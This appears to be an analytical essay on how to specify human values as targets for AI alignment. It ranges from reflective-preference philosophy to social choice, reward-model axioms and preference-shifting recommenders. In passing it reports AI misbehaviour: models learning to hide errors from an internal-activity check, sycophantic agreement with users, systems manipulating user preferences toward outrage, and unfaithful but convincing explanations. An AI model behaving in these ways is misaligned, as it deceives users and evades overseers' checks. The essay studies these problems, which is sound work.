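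AI critiques can help raters or reward models find errors they would otherwise miss. Liu and colleagues report that on some reasoning tasks, reward models that write a critique before giving a score usually beat those that give only a score. They also find that a model's skill at judging mathematics and code is closely related to its skill at solving the problems, so it may miss the errors it would make itself. Wen and colleagues had less success with another automated check, which reads a model's internal activity. The method had previously detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the errors their own models had learned to hide.

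Written principles can counteract people's preference for pleasing answers, because a developer can state that a model should correct people even when they won't enjoy it. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but none of its release tests measured it. Principles can also make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into marking criteria, and trained a small model on the judges' marks. It wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played down the same values. The team had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

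A developer could also tell the model who is asking, which would supply some of the context that anonymous ratings leave out. A chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the Pell Grant to those who need it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, the models wrongly agreed with the user 6.97 percentage points more often.

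## Should the target be what people would want on reflection?

Behaviour, answers and ratings show what someone wants at a particular moment, given what they know and feel. People often change their minds once they learn more or calm down, so many philosophers identify what is good for a person with what that person would want under better conditions. A machine that could work out what people would want under those conditions might be able to separate their goals from their mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone.

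### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lose a first-order desire. For example, someone who can't settle down to work may want to want to concentrate. If they also want the desire to concentrate to move them to act, they have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

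Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two drug addicts from Frankfurt's paper. Both want to take the drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain, while the wanton addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who is glad to want the drug. He thought that people exercise free will when they make sure the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, as notes from Pomona College explain, and the unwilling addict fails to do this.

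Unwilling, wanton and willing scrollers would all look the same at eleven at night. Locking the phone would help an unwilling scroller act on the desire they want to win, but a willing scroller would resent it. A wanton scroller has no view about which desire should win, so Frankfurt's distinction can't guide the machine. The person in our example, who quite likes one late night a week, is unwilling on six nights and willing on the seventh.

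Second-order desires can also be worse guides than the desires they oppose. Someone raised to be ashamed of being gay may want not to feel same-sex attraction, and a machine that always followed second-order desires would help them suppress it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks why a second-order desire should outrank the desire it is about, when both are just desires.

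### Advice from a better-informed self

One answer is that a desire should count only if the person would still have it with better information. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of them would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk to settle his stomach. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

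Theories of this kind treat the ideal self as an adviser, not as an example to copy. The philosopher Michael Smith illustrated the difference with a squash player who is furious at losing. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player got that close, he would hit the winner with his racket, so his rational self would advise him to leave at once. Similarly, a perfectly rational scroller could keep the phone beside the bed, but would advise the actual person to leave it in the kitchen, with the volume up in case the sister called.

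Smith can also explain why giving in at eleven doesn't show that the person prefers videos. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he argues that people who judge something desirable will have some desire to do it unless a condition such as tiredness or apathy interferes. So someone may sincerely judge that sleep is better but be too tired to act on it.

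In a paper from the same symposium, reissued as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and ideal conditions to mean imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. The scroller would have to imagine both the pleasure of the videos and the tiredness of the next morning this way. If they then wanted to want sleep, sleep would be one of their values. But someone might imagine both perfectly and still want to want the videos, and Lewis's theory would then count the videos as a value for them.

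### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned this kind of theory into a proposed goal for a superintelligent machine, applying it to all of humanity instead of one person. He started with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", Fred wants box B. To work out Fred's volition, a helper has to imagine a slightly different Fred who knows where the diamond is.

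Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should do this for everyone, changing more than their knowledge. The table explains the main clauses of his definition.

| Clause | What the machine estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What people would choose if they knew the facts | Fred asks for box B |
| "Thought faster" | What they would choose after more or better thinking | Someone replaces an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with one that needs three ropes and a teddy bear |
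| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What they would choose if they had the character they want | Fred, who believes that hatred never justifies killing, gives up his wish to kill a man he hates |
| "Had grown up farther together" | How living and arguing with others would change them | Nobody reflects alone in a padded cell |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which desires they would want the machine to count | Fred has a desire left out |

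The machine would also have to judge how far to trust each result. "Spread" means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" means that they contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened the boxes, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

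Yudkowsky counts wishes as coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of people could therefore block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, which couldn't happen in a majority vote. A standard reward model can't tell strong preferences from weak ones in this way, because the comparisons it is trained on don't record how much each rater cares. Yudkowsky's machine would have to measure how strongly people feel on a scale that works across people, and he doesn't explain how.

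He also wanted making something happen to require more agreement than preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Two days after his first draft, he decided that these rules need not be part of the machine's starting design. If a system requires compromise on everything, people can hardly ever agree to remove that requirement.

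Yudkowsky chose this roundabout goal partly because he thought programmers deserved no more say than anyone else in humanity's future, and that any short list of moral principles they wrote would leave out most of what people care about. He also expected people to keep improving morally. Within living memory, black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and Yudkowsky suspected that some practice we consider normal will horrify our descendants. A machine that extrapolated this moral growth could act on our descendants' objections before anyone raised them. If it found that people would not want a machine to act on their extrapolated wishes, it would replace itself with something they did want or shut down.

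Yudkowsky thought choosing the goal was easier than designing a self-improving machine that would keep its goal fixed and not wipe out humanity.

### Could one adviser compare every life?

An ideal adviser has to know what it is like to live each of two lives to tell someone which would be better for them. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that no single adviser could know this about every life open to a person, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel gave the example of an Amish person who has known little besides life in a traditional community. Someone who has already lived in many other ways can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

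The adviser might forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work, since remembering a life alongside hundreds of others is different from living it. Rosati added that a person's character affects how they respond to an experience. An adviser who could know every possible life from the inside would have a very different character from the actual person, so it isn't clear why the adviser's preferences should determine what is good for that person.

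Defenders can reply that most decisions don't require comparing whole lives. The scroller can try a month of early nights and compare it with a month of late ones. Defenders could also replace the single adviser with many, each with different experiences, who argue and vote in a kind of parliament. But Carlsmith observes that people who propose such parliaments rarely give the rules in any detail, and he doubts that anyone could identify the best voting system without first making value judgements. Sobel and Rosati's objection is therefore weak against using the idea for decisions like when to go to bed, but much stronger against the claim that one fully informed self could define everything of value to a person.

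L. A. Paul raised a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Having a first child can do both. Suppose a machine predicts that someone would be glad to have become a parent, and equally glad to have stayed childless. The first prediction relies on the preferences they would have after parenthood changed them, and the second on the preferences they would have without that change.

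Carlsmith gives a more worrying example. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good. An adviser who had tried the machine would recommend it, either because they had learned how good it is or because they had become addicted. Paul suggests that people facing a transformative choice can ask whether they want to discover what their new life and new self would be like. Only the actual person can answer that, so an AI could give that person evidence from others who have made the choice and let them decide.

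### What if the order matters?

A person can learn the same things in a different order and end up with different values. Suppose someone will read a novel that makes a compelling case for selfishness and spend a year caring for a sick relative. If they read the novel first, they may resent the year as a waste of their youth, but if they care for the relative first, they may find the novel shallow. Either way, they end up with the same information and have made no obvious mistake.

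Carlsmith thinks full information may not settle such cases, especially if no moral truth exists independently of what people value. An ordinary person can't work out from facts alone how to weigh one basic value against another, so it is hard to see why having all the facts would help. Yudkowsky allowed for this by proposing that his machine should keep people's options open and wait if the result depends on decisions they have not yet made.

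Defenders can also hope that most sensible ways of reflecting lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith grants that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to fill the universe with helium or spend his life eating bricks, whatever order he read his books in. Such broad agreement would rule out many disasters, but it wouldn't determine which of the remaining futures a machine should bring about.

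### Why obey a better self?

Even if reflection always led to the same result, a person could still ask why that result should bind them. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which would require something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a universe of tiny mirrored machines that pass light between them in intricate patterns, for reasons he can't explain to ordinary Joe. Galaxy Joe would consider it a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Ordinary Joe has to decide whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

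If values are only what an ideal version of us would want, we can't appeal to an independent truth about values to decide which idealisation process is right. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing one.

The process of reflection could be the same for everyone, such as giving each person all the facts. But facts don't settle which values to keep, and any further requirement, such as calm or empathy, adds a value judgement.

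Each person could instead choose the process they currently favour. But people are often torn about this too, and they can favour a bad process, such as one that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned much.

The process of reflection could also be the one that a person's ideal self would choose, but this is circular, because we have to know which self is ideal before we can ask it. Requiring the self at the end to approve of the process that produced it would not help either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

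A defender can answer that many improvements need no such theory. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no feelings. Telling him the truth would correct a mistake by his own standards. But in many harder cases, things that a person values for their own sake conflict, and more facts may not reveal a mistake. Yudkowsky would give an ideal self less influence the more distant it is from the actual person. Galaxy Joe could then warn ordinary Joe against doing something he would regret, but could hardly make him build the mirrored machines.

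Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their imagined better selves as advisers, but have to decide for themselves which ones to trust and how far. He describes a friend who was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. A machine designed to obey the ideal self would remove that choice, unless it let the actual person refuse.

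### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect reflective values from real people. They object that extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes, because a machine guesses at wishes that nobody can inspect. Their alternative, the moral graph, maps which values people consider wiser than others in particular situations.

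They recruited 500 people who matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked for advice. The others were about a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework and the weapons used in the January 6th riot. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed each participant about what the answer should take into account.

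If a participant gave a slogan, the chatbot might ask what good thing the slogan protects, or ask about a time they had faced a similar choice and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the result on a "values card". One person's card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another's about finding her someone older to talk to. About 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card, including some who had begun with statements such as "Abortion is murder".

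GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and asked participants whether the person in the story had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it against something else. When most participants agreed that a move was wise, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

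Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value gains more from being judged wiser than another if that other value also ranks highly. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, both judgements help D. A value called "Informed Autonomy" rose in this ranking as more people took part, although it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. It was the value most often given by women who had had or considered an abortion, which the researchers take as a sign that the method finds relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. But it came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations with these women (22 per cent).

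The researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that its position was fair. The judgements contained only one small loop, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before it. These results give some support to the idea that people who disagree about abortion can agree about what counts as growing wiser.

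The agreement may be partly due to GPT-4, however, which wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. An equally good story about the opposite change might also have persuaded people. Klingefjord and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. The participants were also all American and spent a median of 15 minutes each, and the researchers did not train a model on the graph.

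The moral graph partly answers Carlsmith's question about authority, because actual people approve each step. But the ranking also combines steps that different people approved. One person might accept that A is wiser than B, and another that D is wiser than A, without either accepting the full move from B to D. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that such chains are valid, but they have evidence for only about one step. Yudkowsky's "distance" therefore remains a problem, even when every step is short.

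### Reflection in conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used reflection to build a separate reward model for each person. In their main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simple game in which a blue character gathers apples in a field divided into four separately owned orchards. The participants had to teach a system what it means for the blue character to behave respectfully.

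Each participant first judged whether the character behaved respectfully in a few contrasting scenes and explained why. A language model then listed features the participant might be using, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied and could revise their earlier answers. The next question was about the scene for which the system's prediction was least certain. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to classify new scenes. A second study with nine people used the same method for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

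The table shows how often each method agreed with a participant's own judgements. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

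Reflection helped in both studies, although the result for the car is uncertain because only nine people took part. When people had very different ideas of respect, the system learned more from a conversation about a handful of scenes than from 30 unexplained judgements. People agreed more about the dilemmas, and there the neural networks did better without any reflection.

The improvement doesn't show that people's reflective values were better than their original ones. Reflection also gave the language model more text from each participant, so the improvement may simply have come from better information about their values. Blair and colleagues found that the method helped even people whose opinions didn't change, which supports this explanation.

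In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. They judged the test scenes after the conversation, so the study measured how well the system predicted views it had helped to form. A suggestion may remind someone of a consideration they had overlooked or introduce a new one, and nobody can tell which from the accuracy scores alone.

### A target or a procedure?

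Reflection can give a definite target when different reasonable ways of reflecting lead to the same answer. The scroller would probably choose more sleep and keep the sister's messages whether they thought it over alone, talked to a friend or tried a month of early nights. A machine could aim for that result and check it with the person, who would recognise it as what they wanted.

When reflection gives different answers, someone has to choose a procedure. Yudkowsky accepted this for humanity as a whole. He called coherent extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic" whose purpose was "to ask what solution we want", and he thought the answer might be something other than extrapolated volition.

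Nobody can carry out centuries of shared reflection before a machine has to act, so the machine would have to predict where that reflection would lead. The prediction would be a proxy, and a machine that optimised hard for it could exploit its errors, as it could with any other reward model. People could check a prediction about tonight's bedtime by tomorrow morning, but they would have no comparable check on a prediction about what humanity would want after a thousand years. Yudkowsky's rule is that a machine whose extrapolations become too chaotic should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

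## Is there one fixed target to specify?

Rules, ratings and extrapolated wishes are all ways of describing a target for a machine. Some critics argue that no description could be complete, because no single target exists. In Großmann's broad version of this argument, someone has to decide what should count as the target, then find out what people want and what each action will lead to, and the answers can change while the machine is in use.

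Großmann also argues that there is no general way to guarantee that a complex system will meet a fixed target, and that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. These problems would remain even if everyone had identical, unchanging values, so they don't show that there is no fixed target.

### Values without a common measure

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some human values, such as liberty and equality, are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. The opposing view is monism, which Smart and colleagues define as the belief that a single value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else. Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

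Suppose Priya must choose between a research job abroad and a job near her ageing father. After thinking hard about it, she can't call either job better. They aren't equally good either, because an extra £500 a year for one of them wouldn't settle the matter. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to give each job a number, which makes either one job better or the two equal. A critic of Berlin can reply that one job really is better and Priya just doesn't know which. Berlin thought that such a conflict could remain even for someone who knew everything relevant.

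Engineers can avoid a single scale by scoring options on each value separately. They then reject an option only if another scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. The table applies this method to a website's rules for moderating posts.

| Policy | Free expression | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 9 | 3 |
| Compromise | 5.5 | 5.5 |
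| Strict | 3 | 9 |
| Erratic | 5 | 5 |

The compromise scores better than the erratic policy on both values, so the erratic policy can be ruled out. The scores alone aren't enough to choose between the other three. If engineers weight the two scores and add them up, the permissive policy ranks first whenever expression has more than half the weight, and the strict one does whenever it has less. The compromise never ranks first under any weighting, although many people might choose it.

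The machine still has to act on one policy. Spizzirri argues that a weighting would bring back the common scale, an arbitrary choice would give up any claim to follow human values, and asking people every time would take too long. The objection to arbitrary choice seems too strong, because if no weighting is correct, a machine that picks the permissive policy hasn't used the wrong weighting. But people can still object that a machine or its developer made the choice for them.

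A partial specification is also possible when values are incommensurable. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, accept that nobody can work out an ideal ranking of outcomes for a whole society, but argue that a partial ordering is possible and that developers can in practice align machines with it. In the example, people who disagree about everything else could still agree to reject the erratic policy.

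### Combining many rankings

Even if each person could rank every option, someone would have to combine the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a method for doing this should meet. The method should produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only method that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

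*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies this work to AI and describes the majority cycles that cause much of the trouble. Suppose the town that was dividing its budget between roads, schools and drains has money left over. Of its voters, 40 per cent rank roads first, then schools, then drains; 35 per cent rank schools first, then drains, then roads; and 25 per cent rank drains first, then roads, then schools. So 65 per cent prefer roads to schools, 75 per cent prefer schools to drains, and 60 per cent prefer drains to roads. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of these majorities.

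| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, drains over roads | Roads |
| Borda count | Ranks options by their average win rate | Schools |
| Maximal lotteries | Chooses at random, with odds that no single option beats on average | Roads 50%, drains 30%, schools 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a standard reward model follows the Borda count when raters compare every pair equally often. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects maximal lotteries with another training method, Nash learning from human feedback. So developers who choose a training method also choose a voting rule, and in the town example that choice determines what the town builds.

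Arrow's theorem covers only methods that combine people's rankings of the options, so it doesn't rule out averaging the strength of people's preferences, if a machine can compare that strength from one person to another. The theorem also doesn't show that every method is equally bad, or that people can't have good reasons for choosing one.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

Majority cycles arise because people disagree, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the standard way of fitting a reward model can fail even when people agree. They tested it against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires the model to score one answer above another if every rater prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to follow the majority on every pair whenever it can produce a ranking that does so.

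They studied linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. The table gives an example based on their proof. All raters give politeness a weight of 0.5, but 60 per cent give length a weight of 1 and the other 40 per cent give it a weight of −1. Length is measured relative to the short answer, which has a length of zero. The raters compare the first three answers, and the last column shows the scores that best fit their choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

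| Answer | Length | Politeness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short but politer | −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.003 |

The raters split 60 to 40 on every pair, so the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the three answers at even intervals. It can do this using length alone, and it gives politeness no weight. Every rater would prefer the fourth answer to the third, but the reward model scores the fourth lower because it is slightly shorter.

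Nobody in this example has rated the fourth answer. Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can also occur when raters have ranked all the answers, and that it affects a wide class of fitting methods. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof uses two almost identical answers, so the error in it would matter little in itself. Errors on new answers could be larger. Because the model gives politeness no weight, it would score a far politer answer below the short one if the politer answer was slightly longer.

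Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions, based on how many other answers each answer beats by majority. The rule assumes that a linear reward can express each rater's own ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method lets each answer's score depart from the linear formula and looks for the smallest departures that satisfy the conditions. The departures apply only to answers already rated, so developers can use only the linear part on new ones. On one real data set, the linear part violated the conditions 16.12 per cent less often than the standard fit.

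Nasipuri and colleagues report that more complicated polynomial rewards fail in the same way. Ge and colleagues note, however, that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences when the reward function is unrestricted. Their theorem is therefore a criticism of particular ways of fitting rewards. When every rater prefers the politer answer, the target is clear, but the reward model fails to capture it.

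### Facts about people don't settle what to do

Even if a machine knew exactly what everyone wanted, that wouldn't settle what it should do. As the philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1739, purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen. If 90 per cent of raters prefer answer A, it doesn't follow that a machine should give A, unless we add that it should give the answer most raters prefer. That premise is a value judgement, and collecting more ratings can't establish it. Spizzirri concludes that training on human choices always leaves open what a machine should value.

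Großmann gives an example from research on bias in word associations. The data linked both "receptionist" and "queen" to "female", and the researchers removed the first link but kept the second. People had to judge that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

If objective moral truths exist, a machine might learn them from enough evidence, and Spizzirri grants that alignment would then be a problem of estimation. But Spizzirri objects that people who believe in such truths disagree about what they are. Nobody would know whether the machine had found them or had picked up its raters' biases. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that people construct moral truths by reasoning, which suggests giving a machine the right reasoning procedure. But philosophers who share this approach favour different procedures, and data on people's choices can't show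 which is right.

Hume's point is sound, but it doesn't make specification impossible. Developers can state their first premise and defend it without deriving it from data. A hospital that follows its patients' informed wishes has also made a value judgement, and it can still ask patients what they wish. Hume's point does mean that someone has to take responsibility for the premise and defend it, because even a large set of ratings can't justify it alone.

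### A target the machine can move

People's preferences also change, sometimes because of the AI system they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. Normally, one reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step from situation *s* to situation *s′* by action *a*. In the paper's model, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the situation. If no policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have, someone must decide which of those functions count.

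Suppose an app shows a user one item a day for ten days. The user values news at 10 and outrage at 2. The first outrage item permanently changes these values to 3 for news and 12 for outrage, starting the next day.

| Who scores the ten days | All news | All outrage | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | 100 | 20 | News |
| The later self, after exposure | 30 | 120 | Outrage |
| Whoever the user is each day | 100 | 110 | Outrage |
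| Whoever the user has become by the end | 100 | 120 | Outrage |

No mix of news and outrage beats the winner in any row. In the third row, outrage gives the user less reward than news on the first day and more on every later day. Over *H* days, outrage earns 2 + 12(*H* − 1) and news earns 10*H*, so outrage wins over any period longer than five days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for lasting changes between two states. If the changed person can get a higher average reward, a system that maximises reward as the person experiences it and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

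They compare the third row to recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time. Standard RLHF is closer to the fourth, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them, which is one way to understand sycophancy. A shorter planning horizon would sometimes help. An app that planned one day at a time would show this user news, but it might also choose clickbait, which attracts people immediately and loses their trust later.

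Letting the earlier self decide protects this user, but the earlier self isn't always wiser. If the user had acquired the taste for outrage before installing the app, an app that followed the earlier self's preferences would preserve it. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question.

The same numbers could also fit someone who values pop songs at 10 and opera at 2, then pop songs at 3 and opera at 12 after a first night at the opera. In this case, many people would trust the later self. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with different examples, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which self should judge.

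One of their proposals allows a machine to act only if every self does at least as well as it would have done without the machine. If the user would otherwise have read news every day, the outrage feed fails this test, because the earlier self scores the feed 20 and the news 100. But a recommendation of ten nights at the opera fails for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find that each either risks influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it prevents influence they would welcome.

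The flaws in these eight rules don't prove that no other rule could work. The opera example is harder to answer, because no rule that uses only these numbers can treat opera and outrage differently. But people can use other information, such as whether the user agreed to the change or whether the app deceived them. The model can only indirectly represent people's wishes about how their own preferences should change, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these wishes explicitly.

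Großmann extends the worry to whole societies and calls it "performative target shift". For example, everyday contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let machines act independently. Judging alignment by its results would not provide a fixed target either. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People could reasonably have called its behaviour aligned. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the same behaviour would be reclassified as misaligned. Großmann therefore thinks people should set the target in advance, just as negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time.

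### The specification trap

Spizzirri combines incommensurable values and Hume's gap with the extended frame problem. The original frame problem, from a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, was how a reasoning program can tell what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In Spizzirri's version, the concepts in a specification may change meaning as AI changes the world.

For example, a specification might require transparency when that just means explaining decisions clearly. If the system later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decisions, the specification doesn't settle whether it requires clear explanations or faithful ones. Similarly, consent might mean explicit approval until users grow so attached to an assistant that they approve things they would once have refused. Unlike the user in the news example, who came to want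 something else, people in these cases may want what they always wanted, but the old wording no longer captures it.

In Spizzirri's view, the remedy for each difficulty runs into another difficulty. More data about people's choices won't yield stable values if the values conflict. Keeping several objectives separate avoids having to measure them on a common scale, but the meaning of each objective can shift. New ratings keep a specification up to date, but raters may still be thinking in the old terms.

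Spizzirri blames closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what the system does. Retraining a model every month doesn't avoid this, because the target stays fixed between updates. An open specification would allow both the objective and the concepts behind it to change as the system operates. Spizzirri thinks that only autonomous systems need an open specification, and that closed ones are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

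Spizzirri acknowledges that this is not an impossibility proof, since someone might invent a closed specification that avoids all three difficulties. Closure also matters less when conditions change slowly. Laws, for example, then work tolerably well even though they stay fixed between amendments. Spizzirri grants that frequent retraining can likewise keep the gap tolerable, but expects it to fail once a system can exploit the gap faster than people can close it.

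One weakness of an open specification is that a system whose objective changes through contact with people could influence them to adopt values that are easier to satisfy. Someone would have to tell honest revision from manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues found no reliable rule for doing this. Spizzirri includes manipulation among the risks and hopes that researchers could watch a machine's values develop as psychologists watch a child's, but leaves the design of such a machine to later papers.

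### From preferences to roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. A preference is then evidence of what someone values, and the evidence can be poor or out of date. They therefore think most researchers have chosen the wrong kind of target by assuming that people act to satisfy their preferences and that an aligned machine would help them do so.

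Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with the norms of its social role, norms that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A student may want an AI tutor to give them the answers to tonight's homework, but a tutor's role is to help the student learn. There would be many systems, each with its own standards, rather than one powerful system serving humanity's combined preferences.

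This would help with the news app. If its agreed role was to inform readers, it would not have to choose between a reader's earlier and later selves, because stirring up outrage isn't part of that role. Roles can also settle some conflicts between values without a universal scale for comparing them. People expect a judge to put fairness before loyalty to a friend, even if they couldn't rank fairness and loyalty in general.

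Some disputes would remain, because journalists disagree about what informing the public requires and AI companions have no long-established role to copy. A general-purpose assistant may also act as tutor, secretary and confidant within an hour. Tan and colleagues say they are proposing a research agenda and don't have a decisive argument for any single part of it.

### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about values may still agree on how to make a decision. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that machines should follow principles produced by a fair process. They argue that "follow the user's intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when a system affects many people, and don't justify its behaviour to those people, who may have very different beliefs about what is valuable.

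Großmann finds choosing principles through a fair process more plausible than finding a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but moving the problem can still be useful. For example, people who lose an election often accept the result because they accept the voting rules. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. A developer could still implement fairly chosen principles badly.

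One such procedure is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). People who didn't know their own position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk. These results show that the procedure changes what people choose, but not that it is fair, since someone who thinks that people may favour their own families could reasonably reject the veil.

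*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* puts less weight on who helps train a system than on whether it is accountable to the people it affects. Unelected officials already make contested decisions about public health. People generally have reason to accept those decisions if elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials give reasons that others can challenge. Similar arrangements for AI would let people correct a bad decision without first agreeing on a full set of values.

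Other researchers propose managing conflicting objectives, such as accuracy and privacy, without ever resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that this can produce useful systems, but points out that someone must keep making value judgements as new cases arise. That counts against the hope of specifying values once and for all, but most public institutions also depend on people continuing to make such judgements.

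People also cooperate without a shared utility function. Carroll and colleagues observe that we usually help one another acceptably, although nobody has a complete theory of how to help someone whose preferences change. Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and markets to settle conflicts between one person's goals and everyone else's. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, discovers that it increases political polarisation and carries on. The system already does what its operator wants, so a better description of the operator's wishes wouldn't help. A law might help, and legislators can pass one without agreeing on what makes a society good.

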